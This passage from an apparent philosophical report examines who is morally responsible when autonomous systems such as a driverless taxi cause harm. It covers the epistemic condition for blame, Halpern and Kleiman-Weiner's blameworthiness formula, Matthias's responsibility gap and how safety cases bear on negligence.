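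Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with a Bayesian network, using probabilities they admit they plucked "from the air". In their model, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the procedure for judging the test results is unreliable. If the engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test against, the chance falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby think the relationships matter more than the values. They also suggest using confidence figures to compare arguments and to decide where developers can save effort on less critical parts of a system.

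Numbers can also reveal disagreements that people may not notice when they use words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But numbers can make people too confident. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both cases, and keep logical soundness and the search for doubts as their main tests of an argument.

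Neither their report nor the NASA study shows that systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing this, along with whether different assessors reach similar results and whether different acceptable arguments for the same system receive similar scores. Repeatability alone would not be enough, because a method that always reported "medium" confidence would be repeatable but uninformative. The comparison with accidents would be hardest, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Researchers would need confidence figures recorded before release for many systems, and then years of accident records.

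## What a person must know to be blameworthy

After working out how well the evidence supported the taxi company's confidence, an investigator still has to ask what the hazard analyst and the manager were each aware of, or should have been aware of, when they made their decisions. Philosophers who study this epistemic condition mostly use simpler cases than a driverless taxi, which makes it easier to see what each person knew.

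### Four things to be aware of

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John acted freely and had no good reason to harm her. Whether he is to blame may depend on whether he was aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives.

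If John thought the button was a light switch, or did not realise that Mary was on the treadmill, he was not aware that he was knocking her over. He therefore seems not to be to blame, unless the mistake was his own fault.

Suppose John did know that he was starting a treadmill with Mary on it. Some philosophers think that to be blameworthy, he must also have believed that this was wrong. Others think he need only have been aware of what made it wrong, which here is that it would hurt her. The difference matters if John grew up in a deeply sexist society where nearly everyone thinks men may harm women who threaten their pride, because he might have known he was hurting Mary and seen nothing wrong with it.

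The philosopher Neil Levy argues that a person must also have believed she could do something else. Carolina Sartorio disagrees because of a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes. Jones sets out to shoot Smith in revenge, then learns that a neuroscientist will make him do it if he wavers. He now believes he cannot avoid shooting Smith. If he shoots Smith entirely for his own reasons, as he would have done anyway, Sartorio thinks he may still be to blame. A defender of Levy could answer that Jones still had one small alternative, which was to waver and let the neuroscientist force him.

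### How exact the foresight must be

To be blameworthy for Mary's broken arm, John may need to have foreseen a broken arm, or only that someone could get hurt. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think a person must foresee the specific harm, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough.

Vargas illustrates the difficulty with the example of Jeff, a teenager who deliberately makes himself more of a "jerk" because jerks seem popular with girls. Years later, he lays off some employees with no regard for their feelings. The adult Jeff seems blameworthy, although as a teenager he could not have foreseen the layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the teenager could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly at some point.

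The same dispute arises over the taxi. The hazard analyst did not foresee a collision with someone crossing behind a reflective lorry at dusk, but she probably foresaw that the detector might miss a pedestrian in some untested combination of conditions. The general view fits ordinary judgement better, since John could hardly escape blame by saying that he had expected only a sprained wrist. But a description can be too general, because anyone who releases a car knows that something bad may happen, and that knowledge can't count as foreseeing every later accident.

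To blame someone for a harm, many philosophers require only that it was reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the person foresaw it. Miller points out in *The Epistemic Condition* that someone can make all the checks she should and still fail to foresee a foreseeable harm. If blameless ignorance excuses people for what they do, it should also excuse them for the results. Philosophers who accept that principle may therefore have to require actual foresight, and would then find fewer people blameworthy.

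### Belief without knowledge

Gideon Rosen's case of Dorfman suggests that a person can be fully blameworthy without *knowing* that he is doing harm. Dorfman wants to kill his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. This time the powder is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman correctly believed that it was arsenic, but he did not know it, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist, and he is no less blameworthy than if he had known.

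Many philosophers conclude that true belief is enough. A few require the belief to be reasonable, which would let Dorfman use his gullibility as a defence. Others, including Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji, think the belief need not even be true. On their view, Dorfman would still be blameworthy if he had stirred sugar into the tea believing it was arsenic.

Dorfman's poor evidence doesn't excuse him, because he believed that his wife would die. A person who believes on poor evidence that *nobody* will come to harm lacks a guilty belief, so he may have an excuse. Whether he does depends on how he came to be mistaken.

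Philosophers also ask whether the person must have the belief consciously in mind. An *occurrent* belief is one she is thinking about at the time. A *dispositional* belief is one she holds even when she is not thinking about it, as most people believe that Paris is in France. A babysitter who has been told about a child's allergy, but forgets it while preparing lunch, seems blameworthy even though she has no occurrent belief about the allergy at the time.

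### Culpable ignorance

Miller imagines Tamias, a bookkeeper whose employer secretly traffics people. In one version, nothing in his spreadsheets suggests this. In another, he notices suspicious entries, suspects some kind of smuggling and prefers not to look further. He doesn't know about the trafficking in either version, but his ignorance seems to excuse him only in the first.

*Culpable ignorance* is ignorance for which a person is to blame, and most philosophers think that it does not fully excuse wrongdoing. Holly Smith used the term *benighting act* for an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that her later conduct is wrong. Tamias's benighting act was ignoring the entries. John's may have been throwing away the operating booklet unread, or never looking at a sign above the button saying that it started the treadmill.

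### The regress argument

Zimmerman and Rosen use these ideas to argue that people are blameworthy much less often than we think, or at least that we can rarely tell when they are. They do not deny that people act wrongly. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, separates the claim that an act was wrong from the claim that the person is responsible for it, and his doubts concern only responsibility. The argument has four premises:

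1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from an earlier benighting act that she did knowingly.
3. To act knowingly, in this sense, she must consciously believe at the time that the act is wrong, all things considered.
4. Premises 1 and 2 apply to ignorance of morality as well as to ignorance of facts.

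Suppose John thinks the button is a light switch. By premise 1, he is blameworthy for Mary's fall only if he is to blame for this mistake. People cannot choose what to believe at will, so he can be to blame for it only through something he did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away the booklet. If he did not realise that he ought to read the booklet, he acted out of ignorance then too, and we have to look for an even earlier act that explains why he did not realise this. Perhaps he daydreamed through a talk on safety. The search ends only if we find something John did while consciously believing that he should not do it.

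Philosophers call an act against one's own judgement of what one ought to do *akratic*. The argument implies that every blameworthy act is either akratic or the result of an akratic act. Zimmerman and Levy think that people rarely make themselves ignorant by acting akratically. Rosen stresses how hard it is to tell whether someone has done so. John may have thought at first that he ought to read the booklet, then persuaded himself that treadmills are simple. Even John might be unable to say later whether he had changed his mind before he threw the booklet away.

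William FitzPatrick replies that guilt, shame and attempts to hide what one is doing are often good evidence of akrasia. This answers part of Rosen's doubt, but it does not refute Zimmerman and Levy's claim that akratic benighting acts are rare.

### Replies to the regress argument

Most philosophers think one of the premises must be false. The most cautious reply is that the belief in premise 3 can be *dispositional*, meaning that a person can hold it without consciously thinking about it. In Haji's example, Tara believes that getting drunk is wrong but drinks a third gin and tonic without that belief coming to mind. Zimmerman argued that a belief which isn't conscious plays no part in a person's reasons for acting. Rik Peels disagrees. Someone may go to the park because she consciously wants a break, while beliefs she isn't thinking about, that the park is pleasant and that her friends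 meet there, also help explain her choice. Levy replies that people cannot deliberately guide their conduct by a consideration they are not thinking of.

Philip Robichaud attacks the same premise in another way. A driver may think it would be good to check her brake lights without thinking she is obliged to. If she doesn't check them and they fail, causing a fatal accident, Robichaud holds that she can be blameworthy, because her reason to check them was good enough to act on. Levy objects that when a person's reasons are not decisive, what she does is partly a matter of chance.

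FitzPatrick's own reply appeals to *reasonable expectations* and denies premise 2. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. FitzPatrick would blame Potter for this ignorance if he had the ability and opportunity to learn better but failed to do so through arrogance, laziness or a similar vice, even if he did not realise that brushing off his critics was wrong. Levy agrees that blame requires a reasonable expectation, but he thinks we can reasonably expect a person to do only what he sees reason to do, and Potter sees no reason to listen. FitzPatrick also has to explain why Potter can be directly blameworthy for refusing to listen but not for his ruthless deals, if he did not realise that either was wrong.

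Supporters of *capacity-based* accounts go further, and hold that a person can be directly blameworthy for something she was not aware of at all, if she could and should have been aware of it. They reject premise 3 and the claim in premise 1 that blame for acting in ignorance must derive from blame for the ignorance, but they disagree with one another about premise 2. George Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. The stop is normally short, but a dispute at the school keeps her for hours. She forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She bore it no ill will and had no reason to expect a delay, yet many people would blame her.

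The claim that Alessandra *could* have remembered is hard to interpret, because she may have an excellent memory on ordinary days and a poor one during an argument with a head teacher. Levy adds that people do not remember things at will, so expecting her to remember amounts to expecting good luck. Fernando Rudy-Hiller first defended a capacity-based account, but later added the requirement that the person be aware of the risk of a lapse and know how to guard against it. This requirement would excuse many forgetful people whom Sher would blame.

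*Quality-of-will* theorists hold that people are blameworthy when their conduct shows too little concern for others. They reject all four premises, but object mainly to premise 4. An ancient slaveholder who beat a slave showed contempt for him, even if it never occurred to her that slavery might be wrong. Acting from factual ignorance usually shows no such attitude. If John thinks he is switching on a light, pressing the button shows nothing about his attitude to Mary. Critics object that this approach can blame people unfairly. If a man came to believe in slavery because someone had secretly altered his brain, his attitude would be bad, but he would have had no chance to avoid it.

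The regress argument reaches its sweeping conclusion largely because premise 3 is so demanding. Few people who skip the instructions consciously judge that they are doing wrong, but many have the weaker thought that they should perhaps check, or that something might go wrong. If that thought is enough for blame, the search for an earlier blameworthy act will often succeed after a step or two. It will not succeed with Alessandra, who had no such thought. I know of no argument that should persuade someone who does not already share Sher's reaction to her case.

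### Recklessness and negligence

A person who takes a risk she knows about, without good reason, is *reckless*. If she is unaware of the risk but should have known about it, she is *negligent*. John would be reckless if he thought the button might start the treadmill, saw Mary standing there and pressed it anyway. He would be negligent if the possibility never occurred to him although the warning sign was right in front of him. If there were no sign and the button looked like a light switch, he would be neither, and his ignorance would be blameless.

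Alexander Guerrero argues that recklessness can be blameworthy even when the person does not believe she is doing wrong. His principle is "Don't Know, Don't Kill": if someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it unless she believes something morally important compels her to. He applies it mainly to eating meat. Defenders of the regress argument can reply that anyone who is truly reckless does believe she ought not to take the risk, so her act is akratic after all.

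Negligence is harder to account for, because the negligent person did not think of the risk. The law defines negligence by what a "reasonable person" would have foreseen. Miller notes that most philosophers instead ask what *this* person could reasonably be expected to foresee, given her abilities and opportunities. If the warning sign was in a language that John can't read, he might be negligent under the legal test but not under the philosophers' test.

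A person can also be reckless first and negligent later. If John threw away the booklet thinking it might contain safety warnings, he was reckless then, even if he did not suspect any danger when he pressed the button months later. Philosophers who trace his blame back to throwing away the booklet do not need to settle whether negligence is blameworthy in itself.

What a person was aware of also affects how much she is to blame. Miller describes two doctors who each prescribe a drug without checking the patient's chart. One realises that this could kill the patient, while the other thinks only of something minor, such as a rash. Both patients end up in hospital, and both doctors may be blameworthy, but the first seems more so. Miller suggests that reasonable expectation determines whether a person is blameworthy, and that the attitude she shows affects how blameworthy she is.

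### A formal measure

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a formula for the degree of blameworthiness. It compares what a person did with each thing she could have done instead. First, it takes the extra risk:

extra risk = probability of the harm given her act − probability given the alternative

If this is negative, it counts as zero. The formula then reduces the result if the alternative would have cost her more in effort, time, distress or danger:

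blameworthiness = extra risk × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If an alternative has a lower cost than the act, its extra cost is set to zero. N is larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

Blameworthiness also depends on how much a person would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and did nothing. The extra risk is 1, the maximum, but Bob's blameworthiness can be close to zero because the alternative demanded so much of him.

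In another of their examples, a doctor believes that a drug has no harmful side effects and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The literature sent to the doctor warned of this danger, but he was too lazy to read it. The table adds invented figures: a 20% risk of death from the drug according to the warning, zero cost to the doctor of prescribing it, and an N of 100.

| Alternative | Risk of death | Extra cost | Extra risk of what he did | Blameworthiness |
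|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe another drug | 2% | 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 |
| Refer the patient to a specialist | 1% | 40 | 0.19 | 0.19 × 0.60 = 0.114 |

His overall blameworthiness is 0.162. A referral would have been slightly safer but much more trouble, so he is more to blame for not choosing the other drug than for not making a referral.

These figures use the probabilities in the warning. The doctor thought the drug was harmless, so given his beliefs, neither alternative was safer. The extra risk is then zero, and so is his blameworthiness. If the formula always used people's actual beliefs, it would excuse anyone who never checked the risks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore think that in such cases we should use the beliefs the doctor *should* have had, meaning those he would have had if he had read the literature. They say much the same about a driver who has had several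 beers and is sure he will get home safely.

The formula accepts any set of probabilities, so we cannot use it to determine what the doctor should have believed. A defender of the regress argument would ask what he believed when he left the literature unread. We can apply the formula to that earlier omission using only his actual beliefs. Suppose he thought there was a 5% chance that the literature contained a warning like this one, which would have made him choose the other drug. The extra risk of not reading it was then 5% of 0.18, or 0.009. Reading takes little effort, so his blameworthiness for the omission is also about 0.009. He is no longer excused, but he is only an eighteenth as blameworthy for the omission as for the prescription.

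The measure also leaves out some things that matter to blame. If the probabilities and costs were unchanged, the doctor's score would be the same for a rash as for a death, unless we chose a larger N for graver harms. The measure depends only on beliefs held before the act, so his score would also be the same if the patient had survived. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility.

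Blame is also hard to assign in groups. Suppose a fishing fleet takes so many fish that the stock collapses. If each fisherman rightly expected the others to overfish whatever he did, his own restraint would have made little difference, so his blameworthiness score is very low. The fleet as a whole could have saved the stock, so its score is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

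*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. If each was certain that the other would fire, neither increased the risk of death, and the formula gives both of them zero. Beckers thinks both are clearly responsible. He argues that people should first minimise the probability of the harm and then, where they can, the probability that they themselves cause it. Either assassin could have done the latter by not firing, although the victim would still have died.

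## The claim that autonomy weakens engineers' control and knowledge

The doctor who ignored the drug literature could have learned of the danger by reading it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people who make or use learning machines are often in a worse position, because they could not find out what the machine will do by reading or checking anything. He introduced the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for moral responsibility for it. In 2018 Porter, Habli, Monkhouse and Bragg developed his argument and connected it with safety assurance.

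### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer describes in the operating manual what the machine will do, which gives the operator enough control to be responsible for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. Occasionally nobody is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth might steer a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and lose it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks society should bear the cost in that case.

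In a variation on this example, the vehicle steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that no command of his caused the fall. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on information it had gathered on Mars. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child while galloping.

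Matthias argues that such errors are not ordinary defects. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and adjusts to the results, so its designers have to let it make mistakes. A lift that learns the traffic in an office tower may leave an executive waiting for half an hour, even if its makers can prove that its average performance will approach the best possible. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it must find a way to deal with harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

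One of Matthias's examples supports the argument less well. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says they cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm if the program's limitations are clearly known beforehand. But the programmers foresaw false alarms and chose to accept them. If they are not to blame, it is because their choice was reasonable rather than because they lacked control.

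### The argument of Porter and colleagues

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Porter and colleagues make no legal claim, and they leave aside whether machines could themselves be responsible. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person is morally responsible only for what she has some control over, and she lacks that control if she acts from compulsion or ignorance.
2. Control over a system has two sides. *Causal control* is control over what the system can do. *Epistemic control* is control over how it comes to do it, and consists chiefly in understanding.
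3. Conventional engineering gives engineers a great deal of both.
4. Engineers have less of both when a system learns and operates in an open environment, one that nobody can fully describe in advance.
5. Therefore engineers and users are, prima facie, less responsible for what such a system does.

The conclusion is "prima facie", meaning that further considerations could overturn it. It is also comparative, since Porter and colleagues argue that autonomy substantially widens a gap that already exists. They think that delegating a task always opens some gap, even when the delegate is a person, because the delegate may act against one's wishes. Modern technology already makes responsibility harder to assign, since many people contribute to a design and the harm may occur far away and years later.

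People who make this claim add that much of the safety argument rests on confidence in how a system works. Engineers trust the thousandth lift door because they understand the design and have tested the first one. If they cannot understand how a system gets from input to output, they have less reason to believe it is safe.

### Overtaking cars and exercise advice

Porter and colleagues illustrate the two sides of control with a car that can overtake. Developing this ability belongs to the causal side, and understanding how the car will use it belongs to the epistemic side. Suppose the taxi company lets its cars overtake, chooses the roads and maximum speed, and trains the software on recordings of human drivers. The company has decided what the cars may do, but it cannot tell how the software weighs a gap in the oncoming traffic against the behaviour of a cyclist ahead.

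Porter and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate restrictions on what an autonomous system can do from restrictions on how it decides. For example, a rule that an autonomous car may overtake only when the gap exceeds ten seconds would restrict both.

Their other example is a personalised healthcare system. Its advice depends on each patient's conditions, behaviour and preferences, which it learns in use, so nobody can predict the advice before release. Such a system may show *emergent behaviour*, which means it starts to do new things because of what it has learned. Suppose its designers built it to encourage exercise. It learns that one patient walks further on days when she forgets a tablet that makes her drowsy, and it begins to time its reminders to distract her from taking the tablet. Nobody designed it to interfere with her medication. Its learning has changed its behaviour,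 so the designers have lost causal control because they lacked epistemic control.

A safeguard can restore some control but cause other problems. The designers might forbid the system to recommend more than 30 minutes of exercise a day. This would protect most patients from overexertion. But a patient with weak knees might be safest with an hour of slow walking, and the limit could lead the system to recommend half an hour of harder exercise instead. Porter and colleagues warn that such limits may block a safer action that the designers did not foresee. Removing the limit would also be risky unless the designers could tell a good new idea from a learning error, and Porter and colleagues leave open whether anyone can.

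The safeguard supports their conclusion about responsibility less well. The designers fully control whether to set the limit, and they can foresee that one limit will not suit everyone. If the patient hurts her knees, we can ask whether the limit was reasonable given what the designers knew, as we would with any other design decision.

### How much control engineers lose

Engineers lose much more causal control over systems that keep learning after release. The taxis change only when the company updates them, so the company still decides what they can do. The Mars vehicle, the lift, the robot dog and the healthcare system all learn in service, so individual copies can come to differ from the type that engineers assessed, and users also influence how they behave. Porter and colleagues suggest that engineers and users share a duty to give such a system exemplary training data, and that an accountability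 gap remains if inexplicable harm still follows. This duty is demanding for users, who may not realise that they are training the system.

Users may also lose some control over their own decisions. The University of York gives the example of an intensive-care clinician who decides to give a patient more fluids. If an AI system advised her to do so, she has less control over that decision, because developers cannot fully specify the clinical intentions behind a complex treatment. But she can still reject the advice, so Burton and colleagues think the responsibility gap is narrower for advisory systems.

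In her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) examines the loss of control in more detail, adapting an account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, a person controls what a system does if its behaviour stems from their decisions and responds to reasons they would recognise. Porter thinks designers and users always meet the first requirement, because designers decide how the system works and users decide to deploy it.

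They do not always meet the second. In one of her invented cases, a care-home robot helps residents stand up and adapts its force to their preferences. When one resident expresses himself in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders. No carer would pull harder because of a lawnmower's noise.

In another of Porter's cases, which resembles the collision at dusk, trees cast striped shadows across a street and a self-driving car is slow to detect a child. The car signals its passenger to take over but leaves her too little time, so she has control only in theory. If the cause was an undetected error in design or training, Porter thinks the failure still reflects the designers' deficient reasoning. By the same standard, the taxi company had not lost all control over its collision, because the detector's behaviour came from training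 that left out an important kind of scene.

Porter concludes that control and knowledge are sometimes missing, but the claim is in danger of being "overblown". She also denies that a responsibility gap follows, because she traces responsibility to the people who chose to delegate the task.

### Mechanism, prediction and explanation

Porter and colleagues use "how" to refer variously to the mechanism that turns a system's input into output, the ability to predict its behaviour, and the ability to explain why it did something. The taxi company could have one of these without the others. It might predict from a long record that its cars will nearly always stop for children, without knowing how the detector recognises a child. After the collision, an investigator might explain that the pedestrian's outline had merged with a reflection, although nobody had predicted it.

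Prediction matters most for blame because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, foresight usually requires only true belief. A pharmacist who correctly believes that two medicines are dangerous together can foresee the harm without knowing why they interact. An explanation found after an accident cannot change what anyone knew beforehand, though it may show whose work contributed. Understanding the mechanism matters when engineers need it to predict what will happen in new conditions.

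The argument therefore needs to show only that autonomy makes harm harder to foresee. Matthias says that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts working within 1% of their best performance, does not help to settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against errors. This standard of foresight seems too strict. A drug company that knows one patient in a thousand will suffer liver damage, and hides the fact, is to blame for the damage even though it could not have predicted which patients would suffer it.

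Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a lift without proper warnings. He could say the same of the drug company and deny that it is responsible for any particular patient's illness. But responsibility for the sale is hard to separate from responsibility for the illness when the illness is what the company concealed.

The claim about safety arguments also depends on what "how" means. If it means prediction, the claim is true but not very informative, because any evidence about future behaviour would count, including a long accident-free record. If it means mechanism, the claim is more controversial, and is most plausible for systems that must fail so rarely that no feasible amount of testing could show they are safe enough.

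### Drugs, dogs and employees

People often rely on things they don't understand, and we still hold those people responsible. *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) compares opaque AI systems with prescription drugs. A doctor must check a drug's dose even if nobody knows how the drug works. Similarly, a woman whose dog has bitten people is to blame if she lets it loose in a playground, even if she doesn't know how its brain works.

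These cases refute the claim that responsibility requires knowledge of the mechanism. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it requires being able to predict the harm, because in both cases the harm was foreseeable. If the dog had been gentle for ten years and then bit a child without warning, many people would think its owner owed the family something but was not to blame.

Employees are harder to compare with machines because an employee can explain his reasons, respond to criticism and take the blame, even though a manager cannot see what he is thinking. If a manager carefully chooses and trains a competent driver who then drives recklessly, the driver can still be blamed. A company that runs a driverless taxi cannot pass any of the blame to the car.

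Matthias recognises that people are opaque too, and describes examinations and psychological tests as ways of finding out what we cannot see in their heads. Engineers also test machines, but they can often infer less about untested situations from the results than they could from a person's. Someone who passes a driving test at noon can almost certainly recognise a pedestrian at dusk, but it would be unwise to assume that a detector tested only at noon can do the same.

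### Comparison with conventional software

According to Matthias, conventional programmers control every detail of a machine's behaviour and can always find and correct their errors. Few real programmers have had so much control. For example, a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that responsibility gaps also arise with many computer systems that do not use AI, and arguably with cars and pet dogs.

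Porter and colleagues are more cautious than Matthias. They accept that conventional engineers may overlook a hazard or misunderstand part of a system, and that standard measures of test coverage may be inadequate. They claim only that these engineers have a very high degree of confidence. They also conclude that responsibility diminishes rather than disappears, so a large difference of degree would be enough to support their conclusion.

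Engineers can reason about how conventional software will handle untested inputs by consulting its written rules, but the pedestrian detector has no such rules for recognising a person. This advantage is smaller in very large programs, which no single engineer may understand completely. The difference also has little to do with autonomy itself, since the Docklands Light Railway is autonomous but fairly easy to predict. The argument applies mainly to systems with learned components that operate in surroundings engineers cannot control.

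### Whether "epistemic control" is a kind of control

A person can understand something without controlling it, or the reverse. An astronomer understands an eclipse but cannot prevent it, and most drivers control their cars without knowing how power steering works. "Epistemic control" may therefore seem to be just another name for the epistemic condition.

The term can be defended because control over an outcome often depends on knowledge. Someone who enters random numbers into a safe might open it, but she doesn't control whether it opens unless she knows the code. Similarly, an engineer who knew why the detector misses certain pedestrians could correct it deliberately, instead of retraining it and hoping for an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosophers Alfred Mele, Neil Levy, and Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless as taking this view.

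The term can still mislead. If engineers lack control over the detector only because they do not understand it, it would be wrong to count the lack of control and the lack of knowledge as two losses. Negligence also becomes harder to account for. The epistemic condition covers what a person *should have known*, but if control requires actual knowledge and responsibility requires control, an engineer who carelessly failed to investigate would seem to have an excuse.

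Porter and colleagues do not accept that excuse. They say that people can be blameworthy for negligence, including when someone takes too little care to find out whether her actions will cause harm. Burton and colleagues' 2019 paper, which Porter and Habli co-authored, lists a control condition and a separate epistemic condition, and notes that negligent ignorance is no excuse. The argument works just as well with two separate conditions, since autonomy can weaken control and knowledge whether or not knowledge is a form of control.

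The argument does not excuse people who were negligent. The taxi company cannot use the opacity of its detector as an excuse if it skipped tests that any competent developer would have run. If it did run those tests, the hazard analyst may be blameless for not knowing about the danger, but it is not obvious how much further she should have looked. Porter acknowledges in her thesis that it is unclear what counts as negligence for highly complex systems, where even regulators struggle to estimate the risk of harm and to decide how much risk is acceptable.

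## Where safety assurance and the conditions for blame overlap, and where they part

An investigator asking whether the taxi company's hazard analyst was negligent would probably start with the safety case, because it records what the company considered before release. Engineers write safety cases to justify confidence, but much of what they record is also relevant to blame.

### What a safety case shows about awareness

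The table pairs five parts of safety assurance with the four kinds of awareness from the treadmill example and the duty to find things out. The pairing is this report's own analysis and does not come from Porter and colleagues or the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Part of safety assurance | Part of the epistemic condition | Question about the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system and its use | Awareness of the action | Did the manager realise that she was sending cars past parked lorries at dusk? |
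| Hazard analysis | Awareness of consequences | Did the analyst foresee that a car might miss a person there? |
| Decision to accept the residual risk | Awareness of moral significance | Did the manager realise that strangers would bear this risk? |
| Rejected design options | Awareness of alternatives | Had anyone proposed a lower speed beside large vehicles? |
| Search for defeaters | Duty to inquire | Did reviewers look for doubts and follow them up? |

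The first row matters because people can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. A manager may know that she is approving version 4.2 of the software without realising that she is also exposing pedestrians to a machine that nobody has tested in some conditions. A good description of the operational design domain makes that exposure hard to overlook.

The third row fits less neatly. A manager who accepts a residual risk knows that people could get hurt, and that risk might be what makes the release wrong. But by signing, she states that the release is not wrong. Philosophers who think blame requires awareness only of the features that make an act wrong can still blame her if her judgement was bad. Others, including those who make the regress argument, require her to believe that the act is wrong. They would have to excuse almost everyone who sincerely signs a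 safety case, unless they could trace the mistake to an earlier act that the person believed was wrong.

Gideon Rosen's term for the last row is "procedural epistemic obligation", a duty to take steps to inform oneself. Philosophers dispute whether a person can be directly to blame for a belief, since nobody chooses beliefs at will. James Montmarquet thinks a person can be, because people control how carefully they form their beliefs. Michael Zimmerman replies that taking care is an action, while the belief is only its result. This dispute matters less for the taxi company than for someone thinking alone. The company reached its belief that the taxis were safe by planning tests, checking labels and holding reviews, and someone can be to blame for doing any of these carelessly.

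### Knowing that one does not know

Suppose a builder uses a digger on a street, knowing that he has no plan of the gas pipes, and cuts a pipe he did not know was there. His ignorance is a poor excuse, because he could have obtained the plan, dug by hand or left the street alone.

A similar argument applies to the developer of a driverless taxi:

1. She knows that she cannot predict how the taxi will behave in some of the conditions it will meet.
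2. She knows that a wrong response in those conditions could injure someone.
3. By releasing the taxi, she therefore knowingly exposes people to a risk.
4. Anyone who knowingly exposes others to a risk needs a good enough reason and must take reasonable precautions.
5. So her ignorance of the particular failure does not, by itself, excuse her.

Matthias treats the unpredictability of learning machines as a reason why there may be nobody responsible for what the machines do. But developers know about this unpredictability before release, and the better they know it, the less they can claim to have been surprised. This argument does not depend on the developers being at fault for their uncertainty. Guerrero, who defends the "Don't Know, Don't Kill" principle, holds that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be blameworthy for doing it even if her uncertainty is blameless.

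The argument shows only that we have to ask whether the risk was reasonable, even if nobody foresaw the accident. If the builder obtained the plan, dug by hand and still hit a pipe that wasn't on the plan, he is probably not to blame. Likewise, a developer may have had good reason to release the taxi, for instance because it would injure fewer people than human drivers do.

A critic may reply that this kind of awareness is far too general. Everyone who drives to work or sells a ladder knows that something could go wrong. If that were enough for blame, almost no accidents would be blameless. Zimmerman and Vargas would add that a person must foresee the specific harm.

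The critic is right about "something could go wrong", but the taxi company's engineers knew more than that. They had listed people stepping out from behind large vehicles as a difficulty. That describes a kind of harm and suggests the precaution of slowing down beside large vehicles. A reasonable test is therefore whether a competent engineer could have worked out what to do from the description a person had, or should have had, in mind. The company did not need to foresee the combination of dusk, polished metal and a pedestrian, because the third item on its list was enough to justify a lower speed. By the same test, it would have an excuse if a taxi hit a parachutist who landed in the road.

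Almost any precaution looks obvious after an accident, so an investigator has to apply the test to descriptions that were available before release. She must also consider the precaution's drawbacks. If the taxis had to drive very slowly past every parked van, for example, passengers might go back to more dangerous cars.

### Judging a forecast and judging a person

Confidence is about what a system will do, while retrospective blame is about what particular people did. Suppose a company releases twenty versions of its software and is 95% confident that each one meets its safety target. If its confidence is well calibrated, about one of the twenty will miss the target, so one failure doesn't show that anybody acted badly. Nor does 5% doubt make each engineer 5% to blame. Blame also comes in degrees, but the degree depends on factors such as how large a risk a person ignored and how easily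 she could have avoided it.

New evidence also affects safety assurance and blame differently. The collision at dusk immediately gives the company reason to be less confident in its cars, but it cannot change what the analyst knew on the day of release. She knows more afterwards, so if the company sends its taxis past the same loading bays the next evening, it will have a much weaker excuse for a second collision.

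### Facts on file that nobody knew

A company's records may contain facts that no individual has put together. Suppose a test driver noted that the cameras picked up little detail beside polished metal in low sun, while the hazard analyst, in another office, noted that nobody had tested for pedestrians behind lorries at dusk. Someone who read both notes could have come close to predicting the collision. A newspaper might report that "the company knew", although neither the driver nor the analyst knew enough to foresee it.

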